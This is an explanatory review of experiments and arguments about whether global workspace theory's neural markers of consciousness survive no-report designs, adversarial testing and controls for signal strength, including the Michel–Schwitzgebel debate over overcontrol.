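In 2020 Michael Cohen, Pitts and others also found that the P3b disappeared when people had nothing to report. In *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing* (2024), Cohen, Dembski and colleagues combined a no-report condition with the graded masking that Del Cul and colleagues had used. A face appeared for about 8 milliseconds, and a mask followed 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 milliseconds after the face began. In one half of the experiment, people said after each trial whether they had seen a face. In the other half, they pressed a key when they saw an occasional green ring, which appeared in the same place whether or not there was a face.

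In the report condition, people saw 1%, 4%, 58%, 89% and 95% of the faces at the five delays. The researchers looked for a brain response that followed the same steep curve when nobody was reporting faces. They had defined the curve in advance as a clear rise from 33 to 50 milliseconds and from 50 to 67, with little change at either end. They had chosen the electrodes and time windows using data from 15 people, then tested 25 others.

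The P3b rose steeply in the report condition, although it kept rising between the two longest delays. In the no-report condition, it was never significantly above zero. Only the N2, a negative wave over the front and centre of the head at 250 to 290 milliseconds, met all the requirements without a report.

The researchers also trained a decoder to detect whether a face had appeared from the EEG at one moment, then tested it at other moments. If the decoder works across a long period, the brain is probably holding the information in a stable form, as GWT predicts for conscious content. In the report condition, this stable pattern began at about 300 milliseconds for delays of 50 milliseconds or more. Without a report, the decoder worked only at about the same moment as its training data, so the information was present but its form kept changing.

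The N2 is a reasonable candidate for a sign of awareness, but the evidence for it is thin. It didn't follow the steep curve in the report condition, as a sign of awareness should. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the larger P3b hid this pattern. The N2 came closer to the expected shape in people with a small P3b, but the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data. They also found that a curve fitted the N2 better than a straight line, but this is weak support because a more flexible model usually fits better.

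The N2 begins at about the time Dehaene and Naccache give for ignition, but it lasts only 50 to 100 milliseconds, whereas ignition should sustain itself. If the N2 is what remains of ignition when participants make no report, then much of the long, widespread activity in earlier experiments came from doing the task.

### Two levels of activity for the same sound

The best no-report evidence for ignition comes from Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*. The researchers recorded EEG while twenty people heard vowels in noise at several volumes around the threshold of hearing. In an active session, the participants identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. In a passive session, they heard the same sounds but did unrelated tasks.

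The researchers looked at how much the brain's response varied from trial to trial. Suppose a sound produces activity around 0 when the workspace doesn't ignite and around 3 when it does, with a standard deviation of 1 in either case. If it ignites on a proportion p of trials, then

standard deviation across all trials = √[1 + 9p(1 − p)]

At threshold, where a sound ignites the workspace on half of trials (p = 0.5), the standard deviation is 1.80. When ignition occurs on 5% or 95% of trials, it is only 1.19, so variability should peak at threshold. If the responses instead form a single cluster with constant spread, whose average rises with volume, there should be no peak, even if the average rises steeply.

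In the active session, audibility ratings varied most near threshold for every participant. Variability in the EEG also peaked there, but only from about 250–300 milliseconds onwards. In the passive session, Sergent and colleagues again found that the same sound led to sustained late activity on only some trials. They occasionally interrupted participants to ask what was on their minds, and the late activity helped predict whether it was the sound.

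This supports the claim that conscious access involves a sudden change, one that is hard to attribute to preparing a report. It gives less support to the prefrontal part of the theory, because the frontal components associated with executive control were missing when people had no task. The other sources of the activity were similar with and without a task. Sergent and colleagues call the wider spread of information that occurs without a task a "global playground", as distinct from the workspace people use for a task.

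The peak could come from two levels of activity or from a steep but continuous brain response to a noisy signal. In the second case, small differences in the signal would cause large differences in activity near threshold and small ones elsewhere. If the response is steep enough, it is hard to distinguish from ignition.

Cohen and colleagues tried the same analysis on their masked-face data, with limited success. Without a report, variability between 250 and 350 milliseconds was higher at the 50-millisecond delay than at 33, but it wasn't significantly lower at 67. With a report, they found no peak at threshold. The discrepancy may be because they used vision rather than hearing and hid the stimulus differently, but the finding needs replication.

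### Rivalry tracked by the eyes

To test whether prefrontal activity depends on reporting, researchers have used binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and perception switches between the two every few seconds. They can detect the switches from pupil size and small eye movements, so participants don't have to report them.

Stefan Frässle and others used this method with fMRI in 2014. They concluded that dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was active at switches when people reported them but not when the researchers inferred them from the eyes. They took frontal activity to reflect introspection and action rather than perception. fMRI is too slow to measure a P3b or gamma oscillations, so the study provides no evidence about either.

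Michel and Morales (2019), in *Minority reports*, dispute this conclusion. They note that parts of the superior and inferior frontal gyri stayed active in the no-report condition. They also argue that researchers should test whether prefrontal cortex carries information about the image that the person currently sees, rather than study the switches between images. Rivalry can occur between two invisible patterns, so the mechanism that causes switches may have little to do with awareness.

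Recordings from individual neurons in monkeys suggest that prefrontal activity reflects what an animal perceives even when it doesn't have to report it. In 2012 Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos and others showed monkeys an image in one eye, then made it disappear from awareness by flashing another image to the other eye. Neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex were more active when the monkeys perceived the image, although the task required no report. In 2022 Vishal Kapoor, Panagiotaropoulos and others used monkeys' eye movements to track spontaneous switches in perception during binocular rivalry. They could decode what the animals perceived from the activity of groups of prefrontal neurons.

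During binocular rivalry, the images shown to the two eyes stay the same while perception changes. GWT predicts that prefrontal cortex carries information about which image the subject perceives. But visual cortex probably sends a weaker signal about the suppressed image, so prefrontal neurons may simply receive more information about the perceived one.

### Changing the task

Another approach keeps the report but changes what people have to do with the stimulus. In *Task requirements affect the neural correlates of consciousness*, Andersen, Vinding and colleagues (2022) briefly showed people pairs of letters and then a mask. One group of 19 judged whether the letters were identical, while the other group of 17 judged whether they were of the same type (both vowels or both consonants). Everyone then rated their experience on the four-point Perceptual Awareness Scale. The researchers recorded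 brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce.

As experience became clearer, early activity in visual cortex increased in the identical-letters task but decreased in the vowels-and-consonants task. If the activity associated with awareness were independent of the task, it should have increased with the ratings in a similar way for both groups. The step from "no experience" to "weak glimpse" raised late frontal activity more in the vowels-and-consonants task, as the researchers had predicted, but the step from "almost clear" to "clear" showed the opposite pattern, which they hadn't predicted.

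Andersen and colleagues argue that if one task had simply required more attention or memory, the differences should all have gone in the same direction. They conclude that consciousness may have no single neural correlate, because people use different processes to perceive the same thing for different purposes.

The experiment seems too weak to establish this. The two groups contained different people, and the vowels-and-consonants group was slower and less accurate at every rating above "no experience". The frontal region in question lies just above the eyes, and the researchers discarded an average of 333 of the 800 trials because of blinks. They didn't analyse gamma activity or try to decode the letters from frontal cortex. Still, the study is a useful warning that late frontal activity can change with the instructions.

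### The Cogitate collaboration

The largest test of GWT in this area is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on each theory's predictions. The Cogitate Consortium tested GWT against integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself and locates it mainly towards the back of the cortex. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

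The study involved 256 people, of whom 120 had fMRI, 102 had MEG and 34 were patients with electrodes inside their brains. They saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks they looked for a particular face and a particular object, which made all faces and objects relevant and all letters and symbols irrelevant. Other blocks reversed these roles. People pressed a key only for the targets.

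This design is good at removing some effects of the task. When people were looking for letters, they could dismiss both a face and an object because neither was a letter, so a difference in brain activity between the two is unlikely to come from the decision. The researchers also trained decoders on images that were irrelevant to the task and tested them on relevant ones, which would work only if the brain represented the category similarly in both cases.

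GWT made several predictions about prefrontal cortex:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| It carries the category of the image, whatever the task | Supported for faces and objects. Decoders were right about 70% of the time, for about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds |
| It carries the direction a face or object is pointing | Mostly not found |
| It ignites when the image appears and again when it disappears | Ignition was generally missing when the image disappeared |
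| It synchronises with visual areas | The researchers found synchrony specific to the content, between frontal and early visual areas |

Decoders using activity from the back of the brain distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy for about as long as the image lasted. The results also challenged IIT, because the researchers didn't find the sustained synchrony it predicts among posterior areas.

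The missing information about direction is a problem for GWT because people looking straight at a face for a second would normally be conscious of which way it points. The researchers had agreed that a theory would pass the decoding test only if both category and direction were decodable. The missing response when the image vanishes is also a problem, because the workspace should update then. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of how researchers test theories of consciousness, argues that poor sensitivity can't explain the missing response, since the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when images appeared and other areas responded clearly when they disappeared.

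Supporters of GWT have published their own interpretation of the data, as the review notes. They could point out that the theory predicted category could be decoded from prefrontal activity, including for images that didn't matter to the task. Its critics might not have expected this. Supporters could also argue that a few scattered neurons might encode direction and that the electrodes missed them. Finally, people might not have paid attention to when an image ended, because nothing in the task depended on it.

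The last reply is less convincing for an image on an otherwise empty screen, and GWT's supporters had agreed to the prediction before anyone saw the results. Ferrante and colleagues point out that supporters can also revise their claims about brain areas and keep the central idea of a workspace. That would be reasonable, but the revised theory would need new predictions about where the workspace is.

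All the images were clearly visible, so the experiment didn't compare conscious with unconscious perception and can't show that anything in prefrontal cortex makes an image conscious. The category test would have had the same result even if prefrontal neurons briefly registered the category of every face, seen or unseen. The experiment is better at testing whether, while people are seeing something, prefrontal cortex carries everything GWT predicts it should.

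A group that includes supporters of both theories has since published a protocol for testing them in monkeys and mice (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

### Block's objection

The philosopher Ned Block objects that people can still think about what they see when they aren't asked to report it. Someone who watches two images alternate for an hour, with nothing else to do, may well notice the changes, name the images or wonder which will come next. Cohen and colleagues call this the "bored monkey problem" and accept that it affects their own experiment. Michel makes a similar point about introspection, which people can do without reporting the result.

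The objection mainly affects experiments that find brain activity without a report. The prefrontal activity in monkeys and the late activity in Sergent's passive listeners might reflect idle thoughts about the stimulus. Sergent and colleagues gave their listeners other things to do, which probably reduced such thoughts. But when they asked what people had in mind, they selected the trials on which people were thinking about the sound.

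The objection that people were still thinking about the squares or faces has much less force against the disappearance of the P3b. If they were, neither those thoughts nor their awareness produced a detectable P3b. The worry about this result is that people saw less when the stimulus didn't matter. Dehaene and Changeux have argued that people may fail to see even a clearly visible stimulus they aren't attending to. Pitts and colleagues answered this worry fairly well with the second experiment, where the rectangles appeared alone in an attended place. Cohen and colleagues had to assume that people saw the faces equally often in both halves of their experiment.

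One way to prevent people from thinking about a change is to make it unnoticeable. Jan Brascamp and others did this in 2015 by showing each eye a different set of randomly moving dots. The sets looked so alike that people didn't notice when binocular rivalry switched their perception from one to the other. Frontal and parietal activity barely changed during these switches, but it increased during switches that people could notice.

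A critic of GWT can argue that the person's experience switched from one set of dots to the other without any contribution from prefrontal cortex. Michel and Morales say that if the two sets looked the same, the experience didn't change, so prefrontal activity shouldn't have changed either. The result can't settle this, because the disagreement is over whether an experience can change without the person being able to tell.

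### Michel and Morales's defence

In 2017 Michel argued that the main evidence for GWT might be an artefact of introspection. In 2019 he and Jorge Morales defended the role that GWT and higher-order theories give prefrontal cortex in consciousness against the claim that it only helps people report their experiences.

Michel and Morales begin with experiments that ask for reports. In most of them, people report on every trial, including the ones where they saw nothing, so reporting as such can't explain why prefrontal activity is higher on seen trials. The critic has to say that a "seen" report requires something extra, such as holding the image in memory. Michel and Morales give several reasons to doubt this. People can sometimes retain the location of a stimulus they didn't see, and in one study researchers could decode that location from brain activity, including in dorsolateral prefrontal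 cortex, for up to 800 milliseconds. And in a simple detection task, people only need to remember "yes" or "no", not what the stimulus looked like, and the two answers should be about equally demanding to remember.

Two studies of monkeys support their case. Katharina Merten and Andreas Nieder trained monkeys to detect faint stimuli but didn't tell them how to answer until after a delay. During the delay, some prefrontal neurons signalled "yes" and others "no", but only the "yes" neurons had responded while the stimulus was on the screen. In a study of touch by Victor de Lafuente and Ranulfo Romo, the correct button sometimes lit up before the stimulus, so the monkeys already knew what to press. Neurons in the frontal lobe still responded to the stimulus in almost the same way as when the monkeys had to decide.

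These experiments make it unlikely that frontal activity only reflects choosing or preparing a response, but they don't remove the performance confound. The monkeys received a stronger signal on trials where they detected the stimulus, and some of Merten and Nieder's prefrontal neurons responded more to more intense stimuli. A "yes" neuron could be responding to the strength of the evidence rather than to the monkey's experience.

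Michel and Morales argue that many of the negative results from experiments without reports come from fMRI, which can miss differences in prefrontal cortex because neighbouring neurons there often respond to different things. More sensitive methods have found activity. For instance, electrodes on the surface of the brain picked up frontal and parietal responses associated with conscious experience when people did not have to report anything, although the signal was less than a third as strong as in visual areas.

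This is a good reason not to conclude that prefrontal cortex is inactive during unreported experiences. It doesn't rescue the P3b as a marker of consciousness, because EEG recorded no P3b for irrelevant shapes but a large one when the same shapes became relevant. The early brain-imaging studies were impressive because seen words produced much more activity than masked ones across a large part of the brain. If the activity that remains without a task is weak and hard to find, defenders of GWT have to explain how it can still broadcast information widely.

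### Signal strength without reports

None of these experiments is known to equate signal strength between seen and unseen stimuli.

| Comparison | Report on critical trials | Signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Squares before and after people notice them | No | Unknown. The display is the same, but the questionnaire probably drew attention to the squares |
| Faces with short and long mask delays | No, in one half | Unequal. A later mask leaves more time to process the face |
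| Vowels that do or don't produce late activity | No, in the passive session | Probably unequal. The sound is the same, but the internal signal varies |
| Winning and losing images in rivalry | No, in the no-report condition | Probably unequal. The losing image is suppressed |
| Letters rated more or less clear | Yes | Unequal. Accuracy rises with the rating |
| Cogitate's images | Only for targets | No unseen images to compare |

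The experiment with squares comes closest to controlling for performance, since the display didn't change and people kept doing the disk task equally well. But that task measured only how well they found dim disks. Nobody tested how well people in the blind group could tell a square from a random pattern in phase 1, and any such test would have prompted them to look for squares.

An experimenter could try to control for both confounds by finding two conditions with matched performance but different awareness, then showing the same stimuli while people do something else. But performance might no longer match once people stop attending to the stimuli, and the experimenter can't check this without reintroducing the task. The difference in awareness would probably also be small, as it was between Lau and Passingham's two mask delays even when people were trying to see the target.

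## What consciousness enables, and whether signal strength should be controlled

Researchers match performance to isolate the effects of consciousness. But if broadcasting helps people remember a stimulus, reason about it and use it in new tasks, as GWT claims, matching performance may remove some of the effect researchers want to measure. If they don't match it, they may attribute to consciousness effects that were due to a better signal.

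### Michel's argument

In *Consciousness Doesn't Do That* (2026), Matthias Michel argues that researchers have mostly attributed the signal's effects to consciousness. According to Michel, most experiments meant to tie a mental function to consciousness show only that the function works less well when it has to rely on a degraded signal, which is unsurprising. Grilo (2026) posted a detailed summary, written by a language model and approved by Michel, under the same title.

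The article is mainly about animals. Researchers often test other species for consciousness by checking whether they can do things that supposedly require it, such as planning, learning which actions bring rewards, or remembering particular events. GWT attributes some of the same abilities to broadcasting, so if Michel is right, the theory loses some of its evidence too.

Some abilities are on the list only because it seems obvious that they need consciousness. Michel thinks such intuitions go wrong in two ways. People may assume that whatever they were conscious of caused what they did. Someone who freezes as a car approaches will probably attribute it to feeling afraid, but on one theory an unconscious threat detector causes the freezing. People may also assume that a conscious state has its effects because it is conscious. Remembering the tilt of a line seems to depend on picturing it,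 yet people with aphantasia, who report no mental images, remember it equally well. Researchers can decode the tilt from activity in these people's visual cortex, and better decoding goes with better memory. These results count against the everyday intuition more than against GWT, since someone without mental images might still have the tilt in the workspace in another form.

The experiments have a different weakness. As with the masked words, the usual ways of making a stimulus unconscious also weaken its signal, perhaps so much that no process could make much use of it.

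### Why hard tasks fail first

A generally poor signal doesn't obviously explain why some abilities survive in the unconscious condition while others fail. Michel answers that harder tasks need stronger signals. He compares this to competing with an Olympic weightlifter, whom he could match at lifting 20 grams but not at lifting a heavy bar, where he would do much worse.

This pattern follows from the standard signal detection model, in which an unbiased person's accuracy is again Φ(d′/2). Suppose a mask or a distraction lowers d′ by one unit in both an easy task and a hard one.

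| Task | d′ | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 to 3 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 points |
| Hard | 2 to 1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 points |

The damage is equal, but accuracy falls less on the easy task because it started near its ceiling and participants had more information than the task required. In a small experiment, the 4-point loss might not be statistically significant. The researcher could then conclude that people can do the easy task unconsciously but need consciousness for the hard one.

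This depends on how the interference works. If it halves d′ instead, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 84.1% on the easy task and from 84.1% to 69.1% on the hard one, a similar loss. An even easier task, with a starting d′ of 6, would lose only 6.5 points. So a difference in difficulty can explain why one ability survives and another fails, but it doesn't always. Experimenters could check by making the easy task harder until people start at the same accuracy on both, then applying the same interference.

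### Trace conditioning

In eyeblink conditioning, people hear a tone and then feel a puff of air on the eye, and after enough repetitions they blink at the tone. In delay conditioning the tone is still playing when the puff arrives, while in trace conditioning a silent gap separates the two. Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported in 1998 that people who hadn't noticed that the tone predicted the puff could learn the delay version but not the trace version. GWT offers a natural explanation, because the brain has to retain information about the tone during the gap and the workspace sustains information.

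Michel thinks attention explains the result better. Distraction weakens the signal from the tone, which impairs trace conditioning more than delay conditioning because trace conditioning is harder. Grilo's summary lists several supporting findings. People told about the relation between tone and puff still fail at trace conditioning when distracted. Distractors during the gap also reduce trace conditioning in mice. Finally, trace conditioning can occur in quiet non-REM sleep and under anaesthesia.

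The findings about distraction don't seem to count against GWT. The workspace has a small capacity, so a distracting task should keep the tone out of it or push the tone out during the gap. Knowing the rule wouldn't help someone whose workspace was occupied. Distractors in the gap also don't fit Michel's explanation well, since they arrive after the tone and can't make it harder to hear. They could weaken the memory of it, but then "signal strength" has to include both how well the brain discriminates a signal and how well it retains one.

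Learning during sleep and anaesthesia is better evidence, because it happens when consciousness should be absent. A defender of GWT could reply that people sometimes dream in non-REM sleep and that light anaesthesia may leave some awareness. This reply would be more convincing if the learning disappeared in deeper sleep or anaesthesia.

The original experiment was a poor test of GWT. Some participants were unaware of the relation between the tone and the puff, but they could hear the tone clearly in both versions, so the tone itself may have entered the workspace whether or not they learned.

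### Instrumental conditioning

Instrumental conditioning is learning which actions bring rewards or prevent punishments. Some experimenters have found that people can't learn this way from stimuli they don't consciously see. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* reports such a failure. It also reports that when people consciously saw the stimuli, their hearts slowed after a wrong choice but not after a right one. When they didn't consciously see the stimuli, their heart rate response was the same after right and wrong choices.

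This would also happen if the hidden stimuli were too weak to tell apart. People who can't distinguish two cues can't learn which one to respond to, and have no reason to expect one outcome more than the other.

Other experiments have found the opposite. *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* claimed to be the first demonstration that unperceived cues could guide choices through reward and punishment. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, then found that people could learn from hidden cues to win money and avoid losing it, but only if they were attending to the cue's location. Briefly drawing their attention elsewhere blocked the learning. This fits Michel's view well, because attention can strengthen a signal without making it conscious. But the positive results show unconscious learning only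 if people were truly unaware of the cues, and the negative results count against it only if the cues were strong enough to use.

Michel therefore puts more weight on blindsight, where he thinks a fairly strong signal can exist without awareness. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, Kato, Zeghbib and colleagues (2021) studied two macaques with damage to primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys moved their eyes around a blank screen to find a hidden area. Once their gaze had been inside it for 30 milliseconds, a visual cue appeared at the left or right edge of the screen, in either the intact or the affected part of their vision. If they kept looking at the area a little longer, they got a drop of juice two seconds later.

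The monkeys became faster at finding the area in all 20 sessions that the researchers analysed fully when the cue was in the intact field, and in 12 of 15 when it was in the affected field. They didn't improve in blocks without the cue, so the juice alone wasn't enough for them to learn.

The monkeys usually stopped searching after a cue appeared in the intact field, but after a cue in the affected field they kept looking in and around the same place. Kato and colleagues infer that the monkeys were either unaware of the cue in the affected field or unsure whether they had seen it.

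This is good evidence that an animal can learn from a cue it has trouble noticing. It doesn't show that the monkeys learned without any awareness, because an animal with poor conscious vision might also be unsure. The researchers also couldn't compare how efficiently the monkeys learned from each side, because the two conditions weren't equally difficult. Their selection criteria removed 17 of the 32 affected-field sessions but only 6 of the 26 intact-field sessions, so 12 out of 15 may overstate how reliably the monkeys learned from the affected field.

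Grilo's summary also includes instrumental learning in headless cockroaches and in rat spinal cords surgically disconnected from the brain, so the simplest forms of instrumental learning almost certainly don't require a workspace. This is consistent with GWT, which attributes to broadcasting the kind of learning that brings several specialised circuits together. A rat's spinal cord learning to hold up a leg is very different from a person learning the value of an arbitrary symbol.

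### Cues on the wrong side

Moshe Ben-Haim and colleagues (2021) looked for a task in which conscious and unconscious stimuli have opposite effects. Humans and rhesus monkeys had to move their eyes to a target on the left or right of a screen. Just before the target appeared, a square flashed on the other side. Subjects who learned this could use the square to predict the target's location, but a flash also draws the eyes towards itself.

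A long flash made both humans and monkeys faster, and a short one made them slower. The humans reported seeing only the long flash, so the researchers concluded that the monkeys were probably conscious of it too. Grilo's summary gives the durations as 33 milliseconds for the short flash and 250 for the long one, while *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (Gutfreund, 2024) gives 17 and 400.

The result fits GWT, since using the square means overriding a reflex and following a recently learned rule instead. Michel objects that the longer flash also produced a much stronger signal. The short flash might carry enough information to attract the eyes but too little for anyone to learn the rule.

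Ben-Haim and colleagues had tried to rule this out by telling people the rule. People could then use even the short flash, so it seemed to carry enough information. Michel replies that people who know a flash matters will watch for it more closely, which strengthens the signal even though the flash is the same. That seems plausible, but it would be better to test it by measuring how well people can locate the short flash before and after learning the rule. If they did equally well both times, that would count against Michel's explanation.

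Gutfreund also objects that the conclusion about monkeys is circular. Noticeable stimuli can enter working memory and help an animal override its reflexes. In humans such stimuli also produce awareness, but inferring the same for monkeys assumes that an animal that responds like a human also has similar experiences, which is the question at issue. This is mainly a problem for claims about phenomenal consciousness. A supporter of GWT would say that a stimulus that enters working memory and guides a flexible response already meets much of the theory's definition of conscious access.

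### GY's exclusion task

Michel thinks Ben-Haim and colleagues should have made the short flash stronger while keeping people unaware of it. If this made people even slower, a weak signal couldn't be why the unconscious flash failed to help them. In this kind of experiment, which he calls a dissociation paradigm, the researcher looks for a task on which consciousness and signal strength have opposite effects on performance.

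His example is an experiment that Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey reported in *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision* (2008). They showed GY a striped pattern in the upper or lower part of his visual field and asked him to report the opposite location. He could do this in his normal field, but in his blind field he tended to give the real location, and he made more errors as the pattern's contrast increased.

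If GY had received no information from his blind field, he would have been wrong about half the time. Instead, the information misled him, so he was wrong more often than that, and his errors increased with contrast. The result also doesn't depend on whether he would call his experience "seeing", so a cautious criterion for reporting awareness can't explain it.

Michel takes this as preliminary evidence that consciousness helps people override an automatic response and follow a new rule. If so, the result supports GWT. This role for consciousness might also explain why people press the right key for a diamond about equally well whether they are more or less aware of it, since they have no habitual response to diamonds to suppress.

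However, signal strength alone could produce the same results if a weak signal is enough to attract a response but only a strong one is good enough for applying the rule. In the imaginary example below, the person applies the rule on some trials. On the others, the pattern may pull them towards its real location, and if it doesn't, they guess. That gives

proportion wrong = (1 − rule) × (1 + pull) / 2

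where "rule" is the proportion of trials on which they apply the rule and "pull" is the proportion of the remaining trials on which the pattern attracts their answer.

| Signal | Rule | Pull | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Weak | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Moderate | 10% | 80% | 81% |
| Strong | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Very strong | 95% | 100% | 5% |

Errors rise and then fall, although only the signal and its effects change. GY's blind field could correspond to the first three rows and his normal field to the last. The same curve would explain why Ben-Haim's short flash slowed people down and the long flash sped them up.

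To rule this out, experimenters could find contrasts at which GY is equally good in both fields at simply saying where the pattern is. If he still followed the opposite-location rule only in the normal field, the strength of the location signal couldn't explain the difference.

### Schwitzgebel's objection

Michel and Hakwan Lau accept that researchers sometimes shouldn't control for variables that accompany what they are studying. Someone who wants to know whether height helps at basketball shouldn't control for bone length, because having longer bones is part of being taller. Michel and Lau think signal strength is different because it can vary separately from consciousness, as it does in blindsight.

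In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) points out that height can also change while bone length stays the same. People are 1 to 2 centimetres taller in the morning than at night because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day. A researcher could therefore "control for bone length" by comparing the same players in the morning and at night, but this would remove nearly all the variation in height and add a new confound, the time of day. Schwitzgebel calls this overcontrol, which means holding constant part of the thing under study.

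His second example comes from personality research. Extraversion includes sociability, assertiveness and energy. Some people are energetic without being sociable, so energy and extraversion dissociate. But researchers who controlled for energy when studying how extraversion affects popularity at work would remove part of extraversion.

Dissociation shows that two things aren't identical, but not that they are separate. If the workspace makes information available for uses that include telling stimuli apart, then signal strength is part of what GWT means by consciousness. Schwitzgebel concludes that controlling for signal strength avoids overcontrol only if GWT is false, so using this method to argue against GWT is circular.

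### Three causal pictures

Suppose people learn a new rule 25 percentage points better from a stimulus they are conscious of than from one they aren't, but only 5 points better when the experimenter matches signal strength. How much consciousness helps depends on how consciousness is related to the signal.

| Relation | Difference before matching | Difference after matching | Effect of consciousness |
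|---|---|---|---|
| Signal strength is a common cause | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Signal strength is a component of consciousness | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Signal strength is an intermediate step | 25 | 5 | 25 in total, 5 by other routes |

If signal strength is a common cause, a stronger signal makes people more likely to be conscious of the stimulus and separately makes the rule easier to learn. In that case, the experimenter should match signal strength, because 20 of the 25 points would have appeared even if consciousness had no effect on learning.

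If discriminability is a component of consciousness, the 20-point difference is part of what consciousness does. Matching then measures what the remaining components add, not the effect of consciousness as a whole. If the task needed only discriminability, the difference would disappear, and this null result would be no evidence about whether consciousness as a whole matters.

If signal strength is an intermediate step, consciousness improves the signal, and the better signal helps with the rule. Schwitzgebel compares this to education, which raises people's income partly by getting them into better-paid occupations. Someone who controls for occupation will underestimate the effect of education, unless they only want to know its effect within an occupation. GWT makes it quite plausible that consciousness improves the signal, because ignition is supposed to boost activity in the sensory circuits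 where the signal began.

In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher David Chalmers adds several other possibilities. In one, signal strength causes consciousness, which then helps with the task. If the signal had no other effect on the task, the whole 25 points would come from consciousness, and the experimenter wouldn't need to match anything. Matching would do little harm in principle, but it would leave only the differences in awareness that come from other sources, which may be very small, as they were between Lau and Passingham's two mask delays.

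Signal strength could also be both a common cause and an intermediate step in the same experiment. A mask weakens the signal before it reaches the workspace, and ignition may then strengthen what remains. Of the 20 points that disappear with matching, perhaps 12 come from the mask weakening the signal and 8 from ignition strengthening it. The effect of consciousness would then be 13 points, which the ordinary comparison overestimates and the matched one underestimates.

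This suggests matching signal strength before ignition and letting it vary afterwards. Performance on a discrimination task can't be used to match it, because people answer after any boost has happened. Early brain activity would be a better measure, though an imperfect one, as it was in the attentional blink. Supporters and critics of GWT would also have to agree beforehand on when the workspace becomes involved.

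### Replies from Michel and Lau

Michel first replies that everyone should accept a weaker version of his argument. No one would study the effects of consciousness by asking people to close their eyes on some trials, or by giving them glasses that blurred their vision to the point of legal blindness, because every visual ability would then seem to require consciousness. Michel thinks masking by noise often does something similar, and he asks researchers to make sure the unconscious condition contains some useful vision. Schwitzgebel agrees with nearly all of this. The weaker version is enough to cast doubt on many failures to find unconscious learning, and it doesn't assume that GWT is false.

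Michel also denies that GWT has to treat discriminability as part of consciousness. If people could discriminate stimuli only after they entered the workspace, unconscious discrimination would be impossible, and he doesn't think supporters of GWT should accept that. He thinks they should instead say that the workspace boosts discriminability. On this view, differences that arise before the workspace would still be a confound, but Michel concedes that requiring exact performance matching would be too strict.

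This seems right, and it means that Schwitzgebel's original conclusion is too strong. If most of the difference in signal arises before broadcasting, controlling for signal strength could be mostly harmless even if GWT is true. In a later comment, Schwitzgebel says more cautiously that people who accept "a version of" GWT can raise his objection. This weaker claim still makes it risky to treat a null result from a matched experiment as evidence against the theory.

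Michel asks his opponents for a principled way to tell when signal strength is a confound. He suspects that without one they will call it a confound in obvious cases, such as the blurring glasses, and overcontrol whenever they dislike the result. A reasonable answer is that differences are confounds if they arise before broadcasting, but not if broadcasting produces them. This rule is hard to apply, but it isn't ad hoc. It follows from what Chalmers gives as the standard definition, on which a confound can't lie on the causal path between the two things under study.

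His next argument is that the dissociations are much larger than the centimetre or two by which people shrink during the day. Grilo's summary gives three examples:

- The blindsight patient DB was sometimes more accurate where he reported no awareness than where he reported some.
- In the attentional blink, people's discrimination of the second target can differ sharply between delays while its visibility or their confidence stays the same, and the reverse also happens.
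- When neurons are more excitable just before a stimulus, people report higher visibility and confidence, but they discriminate no better.

The last example is weaker than it looks, because people also make more false alarms in the excitable state. A lower criterion would have the same effect, so the shift may change only what people say. More generally, we can't infer from the size of a dissociation whether one thing is part of another. Schwitzgebel imagines a few people with very short bones who stand tall on plastic frames. Their height would depend little on bone length, but bone length would still be a component of everyone else's height. Patients with blindsight might likewise discriminate stimuli by an unusual route.

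Michel also argues that the evidence goes against the idea that consciousness affects task performance by strengthening the signal. If it did, the signal shouldn't be strong without consciousness, but it seems to be in blindsight. More consciousness should also always bring a stronger signal. A stronger signal shouldn't make people worse at the task, but it did for GY in the exclusion task. People and animals shouldn't be able to do the task without consciousness, but Kato's monkeys seem to have learned to do it without consciousness.

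These arguments rule out only a very strict version, in which consciousness is the sole cause of a strong signal. Similarly, education can raise incomes by way of occupation even though some people without degrees have well-paid jobs. Michel calls such additions "epicycles" and says that once signal strength can vary independently, researchers can treat it as a confound again. He is right that it might be one, but it could vary independently in some people and still be partly an effect of consciousness in most.

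Lau objects that Schwitzgebel has changed the subject. Lau thought the field was studying phenomenal consciousness, which he distinguishes from both basic perceptual abilities and access. In his view, if consciousness includes the ability to discriminate things, the word adds nothing to "perception". He also thinks researchers want to know what constitutes consciousness in general, including in other animals and in machines, and not merely what usually accompanies it in people. Unusual cases matter a great deal for that purpose, just as jellyfish, which have height but no bones, would refute the claim that height in general consists of bone length.

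This argument is stronger against GWT as an explanation of phenomenal consciousness than against GWT as a theory of access. The theory's predictions about what broadcasting allows people to do are about access. Chalmers suggests that signal strength may often enable access, which then enables things like planning. Controlling for signal strength could still be useful when testing those predictions, but Lau can't justify it by saying that consciousness has nothing to do with function.

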